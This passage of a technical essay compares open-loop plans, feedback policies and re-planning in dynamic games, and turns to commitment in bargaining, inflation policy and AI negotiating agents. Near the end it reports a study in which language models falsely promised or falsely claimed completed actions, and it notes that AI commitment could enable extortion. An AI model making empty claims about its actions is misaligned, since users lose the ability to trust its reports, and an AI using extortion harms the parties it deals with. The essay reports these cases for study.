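which holds once s exceeds about 0.114, or 11% of the original gap. At s = 0.05, the costs are 0.1225 with plans and 0.1307 with feedback. At s = 0.2, they are 0.160 and 0.139. Feedback still makes both agents hold back in the first round, but its value as a correction now outweighs that loss.

The extra term can also have the opposite effect. In the shared-gap game, B responds to A's effort by doing less. If B's work became more productive the more A had already done, B might respond by doing more, and expecting this would encourage A to start earlier. So whether mutual observation helps or hurts depends partly on whether one side's effort replaces or stimulates the other's.

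### When only one side observes

Now suppose that A sees the gap before the second round while B follows a plan, and that both know this. Given B's planned effort b₂, A's best second effort is half of what B will leave:

a₂ = (x₂ − b₂)/2

B's second effort can't respond to anything A does, so A has no reason to hold back in the first round. B holds back in that round because A will later do half of any work B skips. In equilibrium, a₁, a₂ and b₂ all equal the final gap x₃, and b₁ is half of it. This gives x₃ = 1 − 3.5x₃, so x₃ = 2/9. A contributes 2/9 in each round, and B contributes 1/9 and then 2/9. A's total loss is 0.148 and B's is 0.111.

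| Costs to A and B, without noise | B follows a plan | B observes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A follows a plan | 0.120 and 0.120 | 0.111 and 0.148 |
| A observes the gap | 0.148 and 0.111 | 0.130 and 0.130 |

Whatever B does, A is better off if B knows that A can't observe. A is harmed by B knowing that it can observe, not by observing. If A could look at the gap in secret, B would keep to its open-loop efforts and A would do at least as well as before. Noise reduces the disadvantage because A can now correct half of the disturbance, and once s exceeds about 0.24, A does better when it is known to observe than when both agents follow plans. Neither agent in this game sees the other's plan before choosing its own, unlike in leader and follower games, where one side commits first and visibly.

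Başar and Zhu recall two older examples in which one player has better information about a random quantity. In a symmetric game with quadratic costs, the better information lowers both players' average costs, but the informed player's cost ends up higher than the other's. In a duopoly, the informed firm gains and its rival loses. They also point out that extra information can't hurt in a zero-sum game or in a team whose members share one objective, but there is no such general rule for other games.

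With more than two players, it is harder to tell who influences whom. S K and colleagues represent such games as a network with one decision problem for each agent at each time step. If agent i observes agent j, an arrow leads from j's problem at one step to i's problem at the next, and j must take i's reaction into account. A chain of arrows shows indirect influence. In their three-step example, agent 1 observes agent 2, agent 2 observes agent 3, and agent 3 observes agent 1. Agent 2 never observes agent 1, but agent 1's first action affects agent 3's second action, which affects agent 2's third, so agent 1 has to consider both reactions.

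The method turns each problem into optimality conditions and solves them all together. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The method assumes that everyone knows from the start who will observe whom. This is a strong assumption for negotiating software, because a supplier often can't tell whether a buyer's program reads the replies.

### Cooperation that depends on observation

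In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fixed sequences of moves do badly, and reacting to the other player's moves can help both sides. Two traders exchange parcels every week, and each can send the promised goods or an empty box. Each trader receives a payoff, where higher numbers are better, unlike the costs so far. If both send goods, each gets 3. If both send empty boxes, each gets 1. If only one sends goods, that trader gets 0 and the other gets 5.

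If each trader has to fix the whole sequence of parcels in advance, sending an empty box gives a higher payoff every week, whatever the other has scheduled (5 instead of 3 if the other sends goods, and 1 instead of 0 if not). Cheating can't change the other's future parcels, because they are already fixed. The only equilibrium in fixed sequences is therefore for both traders to send empty boxes every week.

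If the traders can see what they received, each can adopt the rule "send goods until the other cheats, then send empty boxes for ever". Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later week, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

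3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The traders must therefore value next week at least half as much as this one. The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be another exchange at all, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain if either trader may soon disappear.

The threshold depends on the rule. Under tit for tat, where a trader copies the other's last move, a trader who sends one empty box can restore cooperation by sending goods the following week while the other retaliates. The cheat earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so tit for tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3. If both traders know which week is the last, these rules stop working. Both will cheat in the last week whatever has happened before, which removes the reason to cooperate in the week before that, and so on back to the first week.

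Both rules depend on history. Last week's parcel has no effect on what this week's parcels are worth, so Markov strategies ignore it and lead to empty boxes, just as the fixed sequences do. The traders need to remember earlier conduct, even if only as one bit that records whether anyone has cheated. Observation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two traders who always send empty boxes are still in equilibrium.

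The same device would work in the shared-gap game if the agents faced a new gap every week. If they fix their plans at the start of each week and see each other's efforts afterwards, they could agree on the joint optimum, with a cost of 0.111 each, and return permanently to the open-loop equilibrium if either puts in less effort than agreed. An agent that cheats lowers its cost to 0.103 for one week, but its cost is then 0.120 every week after that. This threat deters cheating if δ is at least 25/52, or about 0.48. No such threat is credible within a single two-round game, because in the last round each agent has only one best effort for any remaining gap.

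### When plans and policies lead to the same outcome

A feedback equilibrium usually takes much more computation to find than an open-loop one, so it helps to know when the difference between the two equilibria is small enough to ignore. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which each agent controls only its own state, but its cost may also depend on the others' states. In traffic, for example, each driver steers only one car but cares how close the other cars are.

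An agent with a fixed plan can't influence the others' states, so it can ignore how its own cost changes with them. Chiu and colleagues delete the entries that represent this dependence from each agent's cost matrix and prove that the feedback equations of the reduced game yield the open-loop equilibrium of the original one. If the deletion leaves the feedback policies unchanged, plans and policies produce the same trajectory from every starting point. This happens, for instance, when each agent's cost depends only on its own state. In the shared-gap game, where each agent's total effort can serve as its state, the final gap depends equally on both agents' states, so the deletion changes the feedback policies.

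They also derived an upper limit on how far the two sets of policies can diverge. In a ten-step test, the underlying bound stayed close to the true value near the end of the game but was much looser towards the start. They then generated 10,000 random two-agent games. In one game, the open-loop and feedback trajectories stayed within 0.5% of each other, measured against the starting state, and in another they differed by up to 300%. In many games the deleted entries were large but the policies hardly changed, so strong coupling in the costs doesn't by itself prove that the equilibria are far apart. In further simulations, the gaps were larger on average when the agents' dynamics differed more.

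For large groups, the difference between the open-loop and feedback equilibria depends on how quickly the coupling weakens as the group grows. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) starts from a reference game in which no player's cost contains products of different players' states. In its feedback equilibrium, each player's action depends only on that player's own state. Players therefore can't influence each other's actions, so the extra term is zero and the two equilibria are identical, even with random disturbances.

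Cohen and Jian then change the cost matrices by at most ε and prove that the mean-square difference between the two equilibria is at most

K · N³ · ε²

where N is the number of players and K depends on the length of the game but not on N. If ε shrinks faster than N^(−3/2), the equilibria converge. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/N², doubling the number of players halves the bound. The proof needs a sufficiently large group and weak interactions throughout. It doesn't cover the shared-gap game with ten agents, because everyone there still pays for the same gap and the coupling doesn't weaken at all.

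Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria can differ even when every player is tiny. Intuitively, they should be almost the same, because the others' best reactions to one tiny player's deviation should be negligible. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008; first published in 1988) investigates when this intuition is correct. Fudenberg and Levine also found a counterexample, which *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, 2013) describes as a two-stage game with a continuum of players, so many that no single one affects the total. The equilibria in that game differ because the players can observe every individual's past actions.

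In a fishing community, for example, one extra fish makes no measurable difference to the stock, so neighbours who watch only the stock won't react to it. If they can see who took the fish, they can all react at once, and a tiny deviation can have a large consequence for the person who made it. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel objects that such detailed observation conflicts with the reason for using a continuum of players. She proves that the equivalence does hold for a large class of games in which players observe only their own state and a global state that no single player can affect. A market of AI agents could be of either kind, depending on whether the agents see only prices or also each other's records.

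### Zero-sum games and the drifting position

In zero-sum games, the extra term vanishes for a different reason. Suppose B now wants to keep the gap open and can add to it, so that x₂ = 1 − a₁ + b₁ and x₃ = x₂ − a₂ + b₂. A's cost is

x₃² + a₁² + a₂² − 4(b₁² + b₂²)

and B's cost is the negative of this. With fixed plans, each of A's efforts equals x₃ and each of B's equals x₃/4. The final gap is therefore x₃ = 1 − 2x₃ + x₃/2, or 0.4, and A contributes 0.4 in each round against B's 0.1.

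With feedback, both agents base their second effort on x₂, the gap left after the first round. A contributes 4x₂/7 and B contributes x₂/7, so A's remaining cost after the first round is 4x₂²/7. Working backwards gives the same formulas for the first efforts, so x₂ = 0.7 and the agents contribute 0.4 and 0.1 in both rounds, exactly as before.

B's reaction doesn't matter to A here because B has already chosen its best action. A small change in B's effort therefore has no first-order effect on B's cost, or on A's, which is the negative of B's. In the general equations, q is zero, however strongly B responds to the state. In the original shared-gap game, by contrast, B's best effort is less than A would like, so A gains when B does more.

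Earlier theorems showed that if a zero-sum game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs has a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same trajectory. Gupta and colleagues extended the comparison to nonlinear games, where algorithms can usually find only local equilibria, in which no player gains by a small change in strategy. They show that the trajectory of every local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first- and second-order conditions that a local open-loop equilibrium must meet. If the trajectory also meets a stricter condition for feedback equilibria, it is a local open-loop equilibrium. Conversely, they show only that a local open-loop equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium.

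The first-order result still holds when the agents' actions are limited, for example by a maximum steering angle, although q is then not always zero. An agent at its limit might prefer to go further, so a change in its action would matter to the other. But an agent stuck at its limit doesn't react to small changes in the state, so ∂π₂/∂x is zero instead. The result requires that no agent at its limit would have chosen the same action without the limit.

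Even if a plan and a feedback policy produce the same trajectory when nothing unexpected happens, the plan does worse when something does. In the zero-sum version, if noise of variance s² disturbs the gap between the rounds, A's expected cost rises by s² with plans but only by 4s²/7 with feedback.

The drifting position from the control examples seems to contradict all this. It can be read as a zero-sum game against an adversary that chooses each disturbance, between −1 and 1, to push the position as far from zero as possible after ten steps. The agent's worst error was 10 with the best plan but only 1 with feedback.

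The zero-sum results compare equilibria where they exist, but this game has no equilibrium in unrandomised plans. If the agent's corrections add up to U and the disturbances to W, the final error is |U + W|. For any fixed W, the agent would choose U = −W to bring the error to zero. The adversary would then switch to ten pushes in the same direction, producing an error of at least 10, and the two would keep changing their plans indefinitely. The worst error of 10 is what the agent can guarantee if the adversary knows its plan, not the result of an equilibrium between two plans.

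An equilibrium exists if the adversary can randomise. Without feedback, the adversary tosses a coin at the start to choose a direction and pushes that way ten times, the agent does nothing, and the error is 10. With feedback, the adversary tosses a new coin at every step, the agent cancels each push after seeing it, and the error is 1. Feedback reduces the error because the agent can learn how the coins landed only by observing the state. If both sides followed predictable strategies, each could calculate the state in advance, and observing it would only confirm the calculation.

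According to Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, most zero-sum dynamic games have no open-loop equilibrium, although they usually have a closed-loop one. Her simplest example is a chase around a pond. If the fugitive fixed a route in advance, the pursuer would plan to meet him on it, and if the pursuer fixed her route, the fugitive would run the other way.

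## Is repeated re-planning the same as a feedback policy?

An agent that re-plans at every step looks from the outside like one with a feedback policy, because its next action follows a rule based on the current state and the time left. For a single decision-maker, this rule is often close to the best one. In a game, it usually differs from the feedback equilibrium, because the agent computes each plan as if nobody would respond to later events.

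Engineers call the procedure a receding-horizon loop:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It computes a whole plan from that state.
3. It executes the plan's first action.
4. It discards the rest of the plan and returns to step 1.

If the task has a fixed end, each plan is one step shorter than the last. Otherwise the agent usually plans the same number of steps ahead each time, so the end of the plan moves forward as the agent does.

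In step 2, the agent chooses its later actions as if it would carry them all out, although it is going to revise them. In the two-game chess match, for example, three fixed plans each give the player a 42.5% chance of winning: bold then bold, bold then timid, and timid then bold. If she re-plans after the first game, a bold opening is better. She then plays timidly if she is ahead and boldly if she is behind, which raises her chance to 53.7%, the best possible. After a timid opening, she is never ahead, so she plays boldly whatever the score and her chance stays at 42.5%. Comparing the three fixed plans at the start gives her no reason to prefer the bold opening, because the comparison leaves out her later chance to protect a lead.

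A re-planner doesn't experiment, because it ignores its own later revisions when choosing an action and so sees no benefit in information that could improve them. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations, the best first action was worth taking largely because it revealed how the system responded.

### Guarantees for a single decision-maker

Re-planning does no worse on average than the original plan if every new plan minimises the expected cost given what the agent has observed so far. Researchers had noticed this in examples, and Early and Early (1973), in *Performance of the a priori stochastic-optimal feedback control law*, showed that it holds in general, even with noisy observations. At each revision the agent can keep the rest of its old plan, so it switches only to a plan whose expected cost is no higher. This argument requires that the agent's model, including its probabilities, is correct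 and that the environment doesn't react to the fact that the agent revises its plans.

Many controllers simplify the problem by computing each plan as if there were no disturbances, and so lose the guarantee. Suppose a walker can take a cliff path in 10 minutes or an inland path in 15, and gusts sometimes blow people off the cliff. A single plan that allows for gusts follows the inland path. A walker who re-plans at every step but always assumes still air takes the cliff path, and re-planning doesn't help because every new plan contains the same mistake.

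When disturbances are small, though, the shortcut barely hurts performance. For linear systems with quadratic costs and independent noise, re-planning gives exactly the optimal policy. In the drift example, a re-planner whose objective is to stay near zero at every step always plans to cancel the current error at once, which is the rule uₖ = −xₖ.

Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, studied nonlinear systems of the form

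xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ)Δt + εwₜ√Δt

where ε sets the strength of the noise. They proved that noise-free re-planning with a shrinking horizon has an expected cost within order ε⁴ of the optimum. When the noise is already small, halving it therefore reduces the shortfall about sixteenfold. The proof expands the expected cost in powers of the noise:

J = J₀ + ε²J₁ + ε⁴J₂ + …

J₀ depends only on what the agent does when there is no noise. J₁ also depends on how strongly the agent's actions respond to small deviations. Both terms are the same for the re-planner and the optimal policy, so the two costs can differ only from the ε⁴ term onwards. The result requires small noise, short time steps, smooth functions and a quadratic cost of control. The agent's action must also enter the dynamics linearly and have no size limit.

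Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) proved the same order of suboptimality by a different method in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*. Their proof allows actions to enter the dynamics nonlinearly, but it requires bounded noise, a finite horizon, no constraints and a unique best action at each step. With noise of strength σ, the re-planner's actions differ from the optimal ones by order σ². Near its minimum, the objective rises with the square of an error in the action, so the re-planner's suboptimality is of order σ⁴.

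They also tested a system that had to stay above a lower limit, with a steep penalty for crossing it. The fourth-order relationship held for weak noise but failed for some starting points at about σ = 0.1, where disturbances began to push the system towards the limit. Planning without noise gives no reason to keep a margin there, just as it gives the walker no reason to avoid the cliff. Messerer and colleagues conclude that planning for uncertainty brings large gains only when there are large disturbances or constraints.

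Mohamed and colleagues call re-planning the best one can do in practice. On a one-dimensional system, their numerical solution of the full stochastic problem was no better than re-planning and sometimes much less reliable, because small numerical errors had large effects. Messerer and colleagues avoided this limit of the numerical method in their own small example by enumerating every possible sequence of ten disturbances, so they could measure how much better the true optimum was than re-planning.

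### Two re-planners in the shared-gap game

In the shared-gap game, each re-planner first computes the open-loop equilibrium and contributes 1/5. After observing the remaining gap x₂, it solves the one-round game that is left and contributes x₂/3. Without noise, x₂ is 3/5, so each agent contributes 1/5 again and the new plan only confirms the old one. If noise of variance s² changes the gap between the rounds, each agent's expected cost is

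(1/5)² + (2/9)((3/5)² + s²) = 0.120 + 2s²/9

The cost was 0.120 + s² in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.130 + 2s²/9 in the feedback equilibrium. With any noise, two re-planners therefore have a lower cost than players in either equilibrium. They correct disturbances in the second round, but neither holds back work in the first, because neither takes into account that the other will make up for missing work.

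An agent that does take this into account can exploit a re-planner. B contributes 1/5 in the first round and then a third of whatever remains. As shown earlier, A gains against these efforts by contributing only 8/55 in the first round, which minimises a₁² + (2/9)(4/5 − a₁)². Without noise, A's loss is 0.116 and B's is 0.135. B planned for a gap of 0.600 after the first round, finds one of 0.655, and makes a new plan from there.

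B could play this game every week and lose every time, because it starts each plan from the current gap without considering how the gap arose. Even if B kept records, it would need many games to detect the pattern. With noise of s = 0.1, a single gap that is 0.055 too large is unremarkable. After 25 games, the average has a standard error of 0.02, so the discrepancy would begin to stand out.

Suppose two designers each choose between a re-planner and the feedback-equilibrium policy, which contributes 2/13 in the first round.

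| Costs to A and B, without noise | B re-plans | B uses the feedback policy |
|---|---|---|
| A re-plans | 0.120 and 0.120 | 0.133 and 0.116 |
| A uses the feedback policy | 0.116 and 0.133 | 0.130 and 0.130 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each designer does better with the feedback policy whatever the other chooses, but both would do better if they both chose re-planners. Noise doesn't change the choice, because it adds 2s²/9 to every cost in the table.

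### Putting reactions into the plan

A re-planner can also reproduce the feedback equilibrium if it uses the right terminal cost, which is an estimate of its costs after the plan ends. Suppose both agents plan only one round ahead. If both use 2x₂²/9, the true cost of a second round in which both agents respond to the gap, each contributes 2/13 in the first round, as in the feedback equilibrium. If A instead uses (x₂ − b₂)²/2, its cost when B's second effort is fixed at b₂ = 1/5, and B does likewise, each contributes 1/5. Both formulas give a cost of 0.08 at a gap of 0.6, but a small increase in that gap raises the cost by about 0.27 per unit if B will react and 0.40 if B won't.

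Benenati and Grammatico (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, apply this idea to infinite-horizon games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They derive a terminal cost that makes finite-horizon re-planning reproduce the infinite-horizon open-loop equilibrium, even when there are limits on states and actions. Each plan has to end in a region where the agents can follow the unconstrained equilibrium from then on without breaking a limit. They also prove that the system then settles at its target, whereas some early attempts at re-planning by non-cooperating controllers produced unstable systems. To reproduce the feedback equilibrium, they change both the terminal cost and how each plan predicts the other agents' actions, but this version matches the equilibrium only when there are no constraints.

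*An Empirical Investigation of Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibrium Investment Strategies* (Rasata and Zaccour, 2010) models three electricity producers in Finland that decide how much generating capacity to build over eight five-year periods. It compares the open-loop equilibrium with a "closed-loop" one, approximated by computing a new open-loop equilibrium in every period and keeping only its first investments. How to interpret this comparison also depends on what the producers assume within each plan.

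When the producers knew that demand would grow by 1.5% a year, investments under the original plan and under re-planning differed by about 1% or less for the first 20 years. They diverged later because the original plan had a final date, while the re-planners' horizon kept moving. In the sixth period, producers following the original plan built no new base-load plants (which run around the clock), while each re-planning producer added 573 megawatts. With a planning horizon of ten periods instead of eight, no investment in the first six periods differed by more than 11 megawatts.

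With uncertain demand, the differences were large from the second period. On the path where demand grew by 1.5% a year, one producer built 1,646 megawatts of peak capacity under the original plan and 1,057 with re-planning. Rasata and Zaccour conclude that the information structure matters when demand is uncertain but hardly matters in the short run when demand is known.

The second half of that conclusion follows largely from their method. When nothing unexpected happens, re-planning an open-loop equilibrium only reproduces the original plan, as in the shared-gap game. Their approximation assumes that the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria start with the same actions. That is true for a single decision-maker but false in the shared-gap game, where the first efforts are 1/5 and 2/13 even without noise. The study therefore doesn't show whether a true feedback equilibrium would have been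 close to the plan. The result for uncertain demand is also hard to interpret, because the original plan already contained a separate investment for each way demand might develop. An inability to respond to demand therefore doesn't explain the difference.

### Racing cars

*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) compares planners in simulated races between two cars that both re-plan throughout. A car with a top speed of 30 metres per second started 50 metres ahead of one that could reach 40. A "sequential" planner predicted that the other car would continue straight at constant speed, and planned around that prediction. The other planners computed either an open-loop or a feedback equilibrium for both cars together. The researchers ran 260 simulations for each pairing of planners. The table gives the average time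 the faster car took to overtake and the share of runs with a collision.

| Leading car's planner | Trailing car: sequential | Trailing car: open-loop | Trailing car: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 8.20 s, 10.8% | 7.08 s, 9.6% | 6.88 s, 12.7% |
| Open-loop | 8.60 s, 0.4% | 7.86 s, 0% | 7.20 s, 10.6% |
| Feedback | 8.81 s, 0.4% | 7.62 s, 1.9% | 7.14 s, 0% |

Cars that computed the same type of equilibrium never collided, because each behaved as the other had predicted. When the leading car computed an open-loop equilibrium and the trailing car a feedback one, they collided about as often as two sequential planners did. Re-planning throughout the race did not make up for wrong assumptions about how the other car made decisions.

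In a second set of runs, the trailing car gave ten times as much weight to avoiding collisions, and the leading car's equilibrium planners accounted for this. Against a sequential planner, a leading car using the feedback equilibrium now held back the faster trailing car for 14.4 seconds on average, often by blocking, compared with 10.9 seconds for the open-loop equilibrium. But it collided in 6.7% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the open-loop equilibrium. For a trailing car, neither equilibrium was consistently better, and Rowold and colleagues do not recommend one over the other for racing in general.

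Some of the difference may come from the algorithm, which improves an initial guess step by step in a game that can have several equilibria. *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (Rowold, 2023) reports the opposite pattern in an earlier single-step test, where the open-loop solution blocked and the feedback solution gave way. When Rowold started the open-loop algorithm from the feedback solution, it stopped there immediately. The simulations therefore support the claim that mismatched assumptions are dangerous more strongly than the claim that either type of equilibrium makes a car more aggressive.

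### Influencing the other side, and waiting for it

Re-planning corrects wrong predictions, but an agent that computes open-loop equilibria still can't plan to influence what the other side will do. Peters, in *Game-Theoretic Models for Multi-Agent Interaction*, gives the example of a robot and a person whose paths cross. To make the robot spare the person effort, its designers add that effort to the robot's cost function. In an open-loop game, this doesn't change the robot's behavior, because it treats the person's path as given and the added cost is the same whatever it does. In a feedback game, the robot can take into account that the person will have to swerve less if the robot moves aside early.

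An open-loop plan also can't postpone a choice until the other side has shown what it intends. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is equally likely to step left or right. Stopping delays the car by five seconds. Slowing down delays it by one second, and by then the pedestrian's direction is clear, so the car can pass on the free side. A fixed plan to pass would have to specify the side in advance and would be wrong half the time. The only safe fixed plans are to stop at once, a delay of five seconds, or to slow down and then stop, a delay of six. A re-planner restricted to safe fixed plans therefore stops at once. A feedback policy slows down, waits for the pedestrian to move and then passes, with a delay of one second.

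The contingency games that Peters and his co-authors developed allow for this kind of waiting without a full feedback policy. The robot computes one trajectory for each intention the person might have, and the trajectories must be identical until a branching time t_b, when the robot expects to know the intention:

τ_left(t) = τ_right(t) for all t ≤ t_b

This resembles the causality constraint that Kerrigan and Maciejowski placed on disturbance sequences. In tests with jaywalking and overtaking, the method's plans were more efficient than those from a method that assumed the uncertainty would never resolve, and about as safe. A game with three players, two possible intentions and 25 time steps took 35 milliseconds to solve. An exact feedback equilibrium is much harder to compute when there are constraints, because each step contains another equilibrium problem for all the steps after it. But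 the simpler method takes the branching time as given in each plan, so the robot assigns no value to making the person reveal their intention sooner.

On the road, what an agent will learn often depends on when it can see the other vehicles. In *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning*, Gupta and Fridovich-Keil (2023) consider a car that wants to overtake a truck while the truck hides an oncoming car. Their method uses open-loop strategies while the cars can't see each other and feedback strategies once they can. It works backwards from the last period, using the cost of each period as the terminal cost of the one before. The driver's plan therefore accounts for how both cars will react once they can see each other, even while the view is blocked. An ordinary re-planner would consider those reactions only after the view had cleared. The method assumes that at any moment either all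 the cars see each other or none do. Because the cars' movements determine when the view clears, the algorithm has to recompute the periods of visibility as it refines the trajectories.

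## When does committing in advance pay?

Committing in advance helps when the other party learns of the commitment, believes it and can still adjust to it. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the follower sees the leader's commitment before responding, so the leader can choose its plan with that response in mind.

Suppose A leads in the shared-gap game and commits to efforts a₁ and a₂. B can't change these, so it sets each of its own efforts equal to the final gap, as in the open-loop equilibrium. B's two efforts and the final gap each come to a third of what A leaves undone:

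x₃ = (1 − a₁ − a₂)/3

A's cost is (1 − a₁ − a₂)²/9 + a₁² + a₂², which is lowest when A contributes 1/11 in each round. B then contributes 3/11 in each round, leaving a final gap of 3/11. A's cost is 1/11, or 0.091, and B's is 27/121, or 0.223. A gains by doing less because B makes up two thirds of whatever A doesn't contribute.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither leads (open-loop equilibrium) | 0.120 | 0.120 |
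| A commits to 1/11 a round and B responds | 0.091 | 0.223 |
| A commits to 1/11 a round but B doesn't know and contributes 1/5 | 0.191 | 0.255 |
| Both commit to 1/11 a round | 0.421 | 0.421 |

The leader gains 0.029 and the follower loses 0.103, so together they are worse off than if neither had led. Committing is also risky for A, because it backfires if B doesn't know about the commitment or has made the same one.

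### Seen, believed and made first

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of committing in advance in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who can't give way leaves the other side to choose between giving way and having no deal.

Schelling's main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he won't go above $16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, she accepts.

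The bet helps the buyer only if the seller sees it. Even then, she may be able to undo it by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, because if it refuses, she can sell for $16,000 and it gets nothing. The buyer's commitment is stronger if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

Negotiators also bind themselves through the people they represent. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2 an hour. A government may be bound by a law that the legislature won't have time to change. A negotiator who stakes her reputation needs publicity, because nobody will think less of her for a concession they never hear about.

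A language-model agent may say that it has committed itself when nothing ensures that it will follow through. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made false promises or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. When they had a suitable tool, all five models sometimes made a promise without calling the tool.

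Tang and colleagues can tell whether an agent's promise to a user is empty from the agent's tools and the current turn, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps it. The same check applies in a negotiation. A supplier could ignore a buyer agent's claim that it "cannot" exceed €90 and ask whether the payment system would reject a higher amount.

The order of commitments matters too. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller speak face to face, whoever first makes an offer with these words wins. If they bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives, binding themselves to incompatible prices. A party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's letter can't deter him.

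In the shared-gap game, let p be the chance that B is committing to 1/11 a round at the same moment as A. If A waits, it pays 0.223 when B has committed and 0.120 otherwise. Committing is therefore better for A only if

0.091(1 − p) + 0.421p < 0.120(1 − p) + 0.223p

which holds when p is below about 13%. A needs to be fairly sure that it is first, because a collision costs it nearly seven times as much as leading gains it.

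### Plans that the planner later wants to abandon

A commitment is also hard to believe if the leader will want to break it. After the first round, the gap is 7/11. If B still intends to contribute 3/11, A can lower its total cost from 0.091 to 0.074 by contributing 2/11 instead of the 1/11 it announced. This would also lower B's total cost from 0.223 to 0.182. Both agents would welcome the change at that point, but if B expected the change from the start, it would contribute less in the first round.

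Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but the planner will later want to abandon it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem affects even governments that care only about the public's welfare. In their example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But once the houses exist, dams are worth their cost. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain if everyone could use it freely, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less.

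The general argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policies g₁ and g₂, and the public makes decisions d₁ and d₂. The first decision depends on both policies, d₁ = D₁(g₁, g₂), because people look ahead. The second is d₂ = D₂(d₁, g₁, g₂). If W is welfare, the best second-period policy to commit to satisfies

∂W/∂g₂ + ∂W/∂d₂ · ∂D₂/∂g₂ + ∂D₁/∂g₂ · (∂W/∂d₁ + ∂W/∂d₂ · ∂D₂/∂d₁) = 0

The last product is the effect of the expected second policy on the public's first decision. A government that chooses g₂ when the second period arrives leaves this product out, because it can no longer change d₁. Its choice is then the best available, but the public expected that choice and has already acted on it.

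Inflation is Kydland and Prescott's best-known case. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government minimises the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 2.5%. But people know this, so they don't expect zero. Expectations are correct only at 5% inflation, where the government no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then 5%, and a binding promise of zero inflation would have achieved the same rate without the inflation.

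Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory can't be applied to economic planning when people form rational expectations. Their argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events, not that they predict it perfectly. They also considered a government that estimates how the economy behaves, chooses the best policy, and then estimates again once the public has adapted. In most of their examples this process settled on the same inferior policy, but in some it never settled, and trying to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

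A leader that can't commit for the whole game may still gain by committing for part of it. In the shared-gap game, if A commits to its effort at the start of each round, for that round only, its cost is 0.103 and B's is 0.195. A's cost is higher than if it committed to both rounds, but lower than the 0.120 it would have if neither agent led.

### Committing to a rule

So far A has committed to fixed efforts, but it could instead commit to a rule that depends on what B does. Suppose two traders in a prisoner's dilemma exchange parcels once. If one commits to sending the goods, she will receive an empty box, because the other still gains by cheating. If she commits to sending the goods only if he does, he gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by cheating, so he cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses the same contrast to show that conditional commitments can achieve what unconditional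 ones can't. It adds that conditional commitments are usually much harder for one side to make alone, probably because that side has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behavior.

Suppose the agents in the shared-gap game submit their plans to a platform that carries them out, and A may submit a formula that refers to B's plan. If A commits to match B's effort in each round, every unit of work by B closes two units of the gap. With effort b in each round, B's cost is (1 − 4b)² + 2b², which is lowest at b = 2/9. Both agents then contribute 2/9 in each round, which is the joint optimum, and each has a cost of 0.111. A does less well by matching than by leading with a fixed plan, but matching doesn't harm B.

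A could also use a formula for extortion, by committing to contribute 0.07 a round if B contributes 0.4 a round, and nothing otherwise. If B refuses, its best option is to contribute 1/3 a round, at a cost of 0.333. Its cost is 0.324 if it accepts, so it accepts, and A's cost is only 0.013. A's power to make conditional commitments therefore helps B only if A uses it well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason. An AI system could gain trust by binding itself to erase private information that others reveal to it, but the same ability can enable extortion and brinkmanship.

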